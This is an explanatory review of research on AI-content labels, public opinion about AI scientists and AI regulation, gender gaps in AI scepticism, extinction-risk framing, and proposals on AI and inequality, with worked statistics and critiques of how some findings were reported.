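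In the main comparison, labeling AI-written headlines as AI-generated lowered their ratings by 0.17 points. The drop was about the same for true and false headlines. Human-written headlines mislabeled as AI-generated lost a similar amount, between 0.12 and 0.20 points. Without labels, participants rated ChatGPT's versions 0.23 points more accurate than the originals.

A "False" label had over three times the effect. Altay and Gilardi report effects of 9.33 and 2.66 percentage points, apparently by dividing the changes in rating by six. A scale from 1 to 6 spans only five points, so about 11% and 3% of the scale would be more accurate, but the ratio is the same.

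Their second study, with about 3,000 people in the US and Britain, explains much of the distrust. Some participants learned what "AI-generated" meant before they saw the headlines. The label had no significant effect if it meant that AI had polished a journalist's text or written a first draft from a journalist's sources. If it meant that AI had picked the topic and written the whole article, it lowered ratings about as much as an unexplained label did. People who see an unexplained label seem to assume that no journalist was involved.

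### Why might labels work on some content and not on other content?

One possible explanation is that labels matter when people use content as evidence that something happened. A photograph of an arrest is persuasive because a camera normally has to be there to take it, and an AI label removes that reason to believe it. Most readers can't check the story behind a headline, so they rely on whoever reported it. But when they read an argument for paying college athletes, they can weigh the reasons themselves, whoever wrote them. None of the four papers tested this explanation directly.

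Altay and Gilardi cite an earlier American study in which an AI label reduced readers' trust in news articles, but by much less when readers could see the list of sources the AI had used. This fits the idea that readers rely less on a story's author when they have another way to assess the story.

Other evidence fits less well. The messages in the Gallegos study contained factual claims that few participants could have checked on the spot, yet the AI label didn't significantly lower their ratings of the messages' accuracy. The chatbot in the Boissin study also relied on facts. If people distrust AI as a source of facts, some of that distrust should have appeared in both studies. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* found that people are less persuaded by a model they see as politically biased, so they don't judge arguments purely on their merits.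 They may care more about a speaker's motives than about whether the speaker is a machine.

There are at least three rival explanations. People may react differently to images and text, but this probably doesn't fully explain the difference, because the label in the headline study applied to text (although each headline appeared with a picture). The studies also measured different outcomes, and it may be easier to change whether someone believes a claim than whether they support a policy. Yet Gallegos and colleagues also asked about accuracy and sharing, and found no effect on those either. The third explanation, the wording of the labels, is harder to dismiss because only Gallegos and colleagues' label called the AI an expert.

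Sample size probably isn't the reason. Judging from the standard error, changes in opinion in the Gallegos study had an SD of about 16 points. The smallest effect of a plain AI label on belief in the image experiments, 0.14 SD, would then be about 2.3 points, which is outside the Gallegos study's interval for the difference between the AI label and no label. Converting between the different scales is rough, but the study would probably have detected an effect if labels worked as well on arguments as on images.

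A better test would use the same plain label and the same topic throughout. Some participants would read a report that an event happened, and others would read an argument that didn't depend on whether it happened. If the label lowered belief in the report but didn't make the argument less persuasive, the explanation based on evidence would be much stronger.

### Are labels worth their cost?

The main argument against a general AI label is that it doesn't help people tell true content from false. In Altay and Gilardi's control group, true headlines scored 1.32 points higher than false ones. An AI label that lowers both scores by a similar amount leaves that gap about the same, while a "False" label on the false headlines widens it by more than half a point. Altay and Gilardi therefore argue that platforms should label harmful content as harmful, whether a person or AI made it.

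That is hard to do at scale, because someone has to establish that each item is false. But detecting every AI-generated item is also hard, and mistakes cause problems of their own. Wittenberg and colleagues warn that if some AI images carry labels, people may assume that unlabeled images are authentic. Altay and Gilardi found no sign of this effect with headlines. Labels had no significant effect on trust in the news either. Both findings come from a single short session, though, and people who see such labels every day might respond differently. They might also stop noticing the labels, which is a reason to reserve them for riskier content.

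The EU's exemption for reviewed text avoids part of the loss of trust that Altay and Gilardi found. If a journalist uses AI to improve a draft and an editor takes responsibility for the result, the article needs no label. If news organizations label only articles that no editor has properly checked, readers who assume that a labelled article was fully automated will usually be right. The exemption doesn't cover deepfakes, but the evidence for labelling is strongest for them.

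The argument from transparency doesn't depend on persuasion. People may want to know whether a machine wrote what they are reading, just as they may want to know who paid for an advert, even if the answer doesn't change their opinion. Large majorities in Altay and Gilardi's first study wanted AI-generated content labeled. In the image experiments, participants said that labels mentioning AI helped them understand how the image was made much more than labels that only warned it was false or misleading. On this view, the result on policy messages is mildly reassuring, because it suggests that the AI didn't need to deceive people about the author to persuade them.

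Labeling offers less reassurance about propaganda, because covert operators have little reason to label their work. The machine-readable marks that AI companies add may be more useful against them than visible labels, provided the marks survive editing. A label also doesn't show who used the AI. From a label, readers of DC Weekly would have learned that AI had rewritten the articles, but not that a Russian influence operation ran the site.

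## What has the journal found about public views of AI risk and about AI policy?

Most Americans, including most Democrats and most Republicans, are wary of AI and want more regulation of it. PNAS Nexus has published two surveys that help explain the wariness and a long review of what governments should do about AI and inequality. The surveys cover trust, jobs and the general balance of risks and benefits, but they don't show how many people fear that AI could cause human extinction.

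### How Americans rate AI scientists

In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative*, Walter, Ophir and colleagues (2025) compared American views of AI scientists, climate scientists and scientists in general. They surveyed between 1,538 and 1,716 adults in each round, using a national probability panel, whose members are recruited at random. The round on climate science was in November 2023, and the rounds on AI and on science in general were in February 2024 and February 2025.

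Respondents rated 13 statements from 1 to 5. The statements covered five factors: whether scientists are credible, prudent and unbiased, whether they correct their mistakes, and whether their work is beneficial. AI scientists scored lowest overall. The table shows some of the average scores, with higher always more favourable.

| Statement about | AI, 2025 | Science in general, 2025 | Climate science, 2023 | AI's gap with science in general |
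|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthiness | 2.97 | 3.56 | 3.62 | 0.59 |
| Benefit to me | 3.34 | 3.88 | 3.29 | 0.54 |
| Sharing my values | 2.67 | 3.19 | 3.31 | 0.52 |
| Unintended consequences | 2.33 | 2.85 | 2.99 | 0.52 |
| Benefit to the country | 3.37 | 3.87 | 3.50 | 0.50 |
| Competence | 3.65 | 3.91 | 3.83 | 0.26 |

The belief that AI science has unintended consequences explains little of why people rate AI scientists below other scientists, although the paper's abstract attributes AI scientists' low overall rating to it. AI scientists got their worst score on this statement, but other scientists also scored badly on it. Across all 13 statements, AI trailed science in general by an average of 0.33 points in 2025, or 0.31 with unintended consequences left out. Trust, shared values and expected benefits contribute about as much to the gap.

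The overall rating of AI scientists didn't change significantly between 2024 and 2025. Walter and colleagues take this as a sign that the negative views are more than a passing panic about a new technology, though a year is a short time to judge by. One score, "benefit me", rose by clearly more than sampling error, from 3.15 to 3.34, while trustworthiness stayed the same. Some people may have found AI more useful without thinking any better of the people who develop it.

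### Is AI a partisan issue?

Walter and colleagues measured politicization by how well a person's politics and media habits predicted their ratings. The main statistic is R², which compares the errors left after a prediction with the total variation in the ratings:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here yᵢ is a person's rating, ŷᵢ is the rating predicted from, say, their ideology, and ȳ is the average. R² is 0 if ideology doesn't help to predict ratings and 1 if it predicts them perfectly. (The percentages below include a small correction for the number of predictors.)

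| Measure | Climate science, 2023 | Science in general, 2025 | AI, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between liberals and conservatives (points) | 1.32 | 0.85 | 0.28 |
| Variation in ratings predicted by ideology | 31% | 17% | 2% |
| Variation predicted by ideology and media use | 49% | 38% | 7% |
| Variation in support for federal funding predicted by ideology and ratings | 61% | 46% | 20% |

AI was much less politicized on every measure. Ideology also helped predict support for funding climate science and science in general, but not for funding AI research.

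A low R² can also mean that people know little about a subject and answer partly at random. Random answers alone wouldn't explain why the average gap between liberals and conservatives was also small, because they would leave that gap about the same. But people without an opinion may pick the middle of the scale, which would shrink both the gap and R². AI may have looked unpolarized partly because many people hadn't made up their minds.

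Newer surveys suggest that AI is less partisan than most issues but far from nonpartisan. The Annenberg Public Policy Center, where two of the paper's authors work, surveyed 1,330 Americans in February and March 2026. Its *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact* reports that 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans. The center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that the figures in June and July were 80% of Democrats and 58% of Republicans. The earlier survey also asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled various issues better than Donald Trump. Democrats were 65 percentage points more likely than Republicans to say she would have handled AI regulation better, the smallest gap on any of the issues. These questions are about governments and politicians, not scientists, so the wider split doesn't show that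 AI has become more partisan since 2025.

### Why are women more sceptical of AI than men?

*Explaining women's skepticism toward artificial intelligence* (Borwein, Magistro and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,049 people in the US and Canada. The researchers collected the data in November 2023 through an opt-in YouGov panel, according to Caltech, where one of the authors works. Respondents rated how far they agreed that generative AI's potential risks outweigh its benefits for themselves and their communities. Women averaged 4.87 and men 4.38, after adjustments for age, education and country.

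Many readers met this result as a different claim. WIA Report's *Gender Differences in AI Skepticism Connected to Risk-Aversion in Women* (2026) said women were "11 percent more likely" than men to say that AI's risks outweigh its benefits. Northeastern Global News' *Faced with uncertainty, women are more skeptical of AI than men* (2026), from Magistro's own university, made the same mistake. The figure comes from dividing the gap by the men's average:

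$$\frac{4.87 - 4.38}{4.38} = \frac{0.49}{4.38} \approx 11\%$$

This compares average ratings, not numbers of people. The scale ran from 0 to 10, according to the paper's figure captions, which appear in The Brighter Side of News' *Women think artificial intelligence is riskier than men do, study finds*. (ScienceBlog's *Why Women View AI with Greater Caution than Men* wrongly gives it as 1 to 10.) Both averages are below the midpoint of 5. On average, women leaned very slightly towards thinking the benefits are at least as large as the risks, and men leaned a little further that way.

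The percentage also depends on how the researchers numbered the scale. Numbering the same answers from 1 to 11 would give averages of 5.87 and 5.38, and a gap of 9%. Describing the gap as half a point on a 0–10 scale avoids this problem. How many more women than men were above the midpoint depends on how widely the ratings spread. If the ratings followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2.5 (an invented figure), about 48% of women and 40% of men would be above 5. Women would then be about a fifth more likely than men to think that the risks outweigh the benefits, so the misreported figure could be too low.

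To measure attitudes to risk, the researchers asked people to choose between a certain $1,000 and a 50% chance of $2,000. Both options are worth $1,000 on average, so people who choose the certain money dislike risk. More women than men chose the certain money. Men and women who chose the gamble rated AI about equally risky, and the gender gap in ratings of AI appeared only among people who chose the certain money.

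The researchers measured job exposure mainly by education, assuming that graduates can adapt more easily. They checked this measure against estimates of each occupation's exposure to automation and AI. Women's jobs were more exposed, largely because more women do clerical, administrative and service work. But women also saw more risk than men with the same level of education. Fortune (2026) reports that this gap held both in jobs that AI complements and in jobs it could automate, so exposure can't fully explain it.

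The study also included a preregistered experiment in which participants read about a company considering generative AI. The researchers varied the chance that the technology would create more jobs than it destroyed. When a net gain in jobs was certain, men and women supported adoption about equally. When the chance was 30%, support averaged 2.63 out of 5 among women and 2.98 among men.

Magistro told Northeastern Global News that the gap "really seems to be about aversion to uncertainty". The experiment doesn't quite establish this, because lowering the chance of job gains also makes the likely outcome worse. Suppose the company gains G jobs with probability p and otherwise loses L:

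$$\text{expected change} = pG - (1-p)L \qquad \text{variance} = p(1-p)(G+L)^2$$

As p falls from 1 to 0.3, the variance (a measure of uncertainty) rises from zero, but the expected change falls too. Women may dislike the uncertainty more than men do, or they may care more about job losses. A cleaner test would keep the expected change constant and vary only the uncertainty, as the lottery question does.

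Women's support for regulation also rose as job losses became more likely, while men's barely changed, according to ScienceBlog. Whatever the explanation, this suggests that policymakers would win more support for AI from women with credible assurances about jobs than with general enthusiasm about its benefits.

### What do newer surveys show?

Borwein and colleagues collected their data only a year after ChatGPT came out, and views could have changed since. The Annenberg surveys suggest that Americans are now pessimistic. In early 2026, 17% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next ten years and 42% expected a negative one. By summer the figures were 18% and 39%, a change well within sampling error. But opposition to new data centers nearby grew from 49% to 61%.

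Heavy AI users are less pessimistic about the technology. In the summer survey, 29% of them expected a positive effect and 29% a negative one. Among people who hadn't used AI in the past month, 9% expected a positive effect and 54% a negative one. Using AI may reassure people, or optimists may be more willing to use it. Even so, 63% of heavy users said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

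In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, 64% of Americans said AI is developing too fast and 8% said too slowly (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten said it was highly important for the government to protect workers, and about half said the same about promoting innovation.

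Simple questions like these let people ask for safety without giving anything up. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) instead had people choose between paired proposals. In December 2025, they showed 14,239 people in seven countries invented proposals for regulating AI in the workplace, policing and warfare. Each proposal aimed either to protect safety or to strengthen innovation, came from either governments or technology firms, and applied either nationally or internationally. The researchers varied these features at random to separate the effect of each.

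People chose safety proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation proposals, or about 56% of the time against 44%. This understates the preference a little, because in about 43% of the pairs both proposals had the same aim. When the aims differed, safety must have won about 60% of the time:

$$0.43 \times 0.5 + 0.57x = 0.56 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x \approx 0.6$$

This preference was clear but not overwhelming, and it held in every country except China, where the result narrowly missed statistical significance. The preferences for governments over firms and for international over national rules were about a quarter as strong and varied more by country. Brazilians slightly preferred rules made by firms, the Chinese preferred national rules, and Americans had no clear preference between national and international rules.

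Lundgren and Tallberg found no significant difference between men and women in general support for regulation, which seems to conflict with Borwein and colleagues. But Lundgren and Tallberg adjusted for how risky respondents thought AI was, which would hide a gender difference if women want more regulation because they see more risk. The two studies also asked different questions, since Borwein and colleagues tied regulation to the prospect of job losses.

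In summer 2025, a survey by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation found that Americans took seriously the argument that regulation could harm innovation. Majorities of both parties still supported all five proposals for domestic regulation that it tested, as well as a treaty banning lethal autonomous weapons.

### What about extinction?

None of these results shows how many people expect AI to wipe out humanity. Respondents who told Walter and colleagues that AI science has unintended consequences could have been thinking of plagiarism or of human extinction. Borwein and colleagues asked about risks to respondents and their communities, and Lundgren and Tallberg asked about risks to "human society". The Annenberg surveys covered 13 areas, from medical research to children's safety online, but not extinction or loss of control. The AP-NORC poll came closest to asking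 about this. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that eight in ten Americans want the government to prioritize keeping AI under human control. People can want that for many reasons besides fear of extinction, such as not wanting a computer to decide whether they get a mortgage.

The best experiment on extinction warnings appeared in PNAS, not PNAS Nexus. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tested the common complaint that such warnings draw attention away from problems AI is already causing, such as biased decisions and misinformation. In three preregistered experiments with 10,800 people in the US and Britain, participants read headlines about catastrophic risks, immediate harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more concerned about catastrophic risks, but no less concerned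 about immediate harms. Whichever headlines they read, people worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophic risks.

This is good evidence against the idea that individuals have a fixed supply of worry about AI. But the complaint is often that extinction warnings take newspaper space, legislators' time and research money away from other risks. Those resources are limited, whereas a survey respondent can be very concerned about every risk at once. To test whether the warnings crowd out other work, researchers would need to look at what legislatures debate and what funders pay for.

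### Inequality and the gaps in policy

*The impact of generative artificial intelligence on socioeconomic inequalities and policy making* (Capraro, Lentsch and colleagues, 2024) starts from present harms. Its 33 authors, including the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, reviewed research on information, work, education and healthcare, and described how AI could reduce or increase inequality in each area. They presented no new data.

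Work is the clearest example. Earlier technologies such as personal computers mostly helped educated workers, but early studies of generative AI found larger gains for less-skilled workers. An AI assistant helped customer service agents resolve 14% more issues per hour on average, and about 34% more if they were inexperienced or less skilled. Among consultants, GPT-4 improved performance by 43% for those who had been below average and 17% for those above it. But a company could respond by replacing its experts with cheaper staff who use AI, and then less-skilled workers might never be paid more for their higher productivity. Similar conflicts arise in other areas, such as health care, where better predictions could help doctors treat patients earlier but also help insurers charge sick people more.

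Capraro and colleagues argued that the EU, the US and the UK all paid too little attention to inequality. They also thought that the EU's AI Act had vague categories and could put European companies at a disadvantage, that American rules were fragmented, and that the UK relied on principles without legal force. They made six proposals:

- Tax labor and AI equally.
- Give workers a say in how AI is introduced, and let people bargain over their data through "data unions".
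- Fund research on AI that complements workers.
- Train professionals, especially teachers and health workers, to use AI.
- Invest in tools and education against AI-generated misinformation.
- Bring more AI expertise into government.

The most distinctive proposal is to tax labor and software at equal rates. Suppose a task costs $100 before tax if a worker does it and $110 if software does. With a 25% tax on labor and a 5% tax on software (invented rates), the company pays $125 for the worker and $115.50 for the software, so it automates the task even though the software uses more resources. Equal rates would remove this incentive, but companies would still automate tasks that software does more cheaply before tax. Governments would also have to choose between raising taxes on software, which could discourage useful investment, and cutting taxes on labor, which would require finding the money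 elsewhere.

Much of the policy background is now out of date. The review treats President Biden's executive order of October 2023 as a step towards a more unified American approach, but Trump revoked it in January 2025. Lundgren and Tallberg describe current American policy as favouring innovation and letting the market lead, and find that it fits public preferences less well than the other major powers' approaches, even among Americans. The British White Paper came from a government that lost power in July 2024. The EU's transparency rules, which the review cites from a draft, have since taken effect, and the machine-readable marks they require partly meet the call for tools to identify AI content. The AI Act contains no tax measures, so the main proposal on jobs is as relevant as it was in 2024.

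There is little sign that any of these papers influenced policy. The review came out on 11 June 2024, after the European Parliament and the Council had approved the AI Act. Walter and colleagues called for open, continuing assessment of how well AI regulation works, and Borwein and colleagues called for policies that address women's concerns about jobs. No government is known to have acted on either paper.
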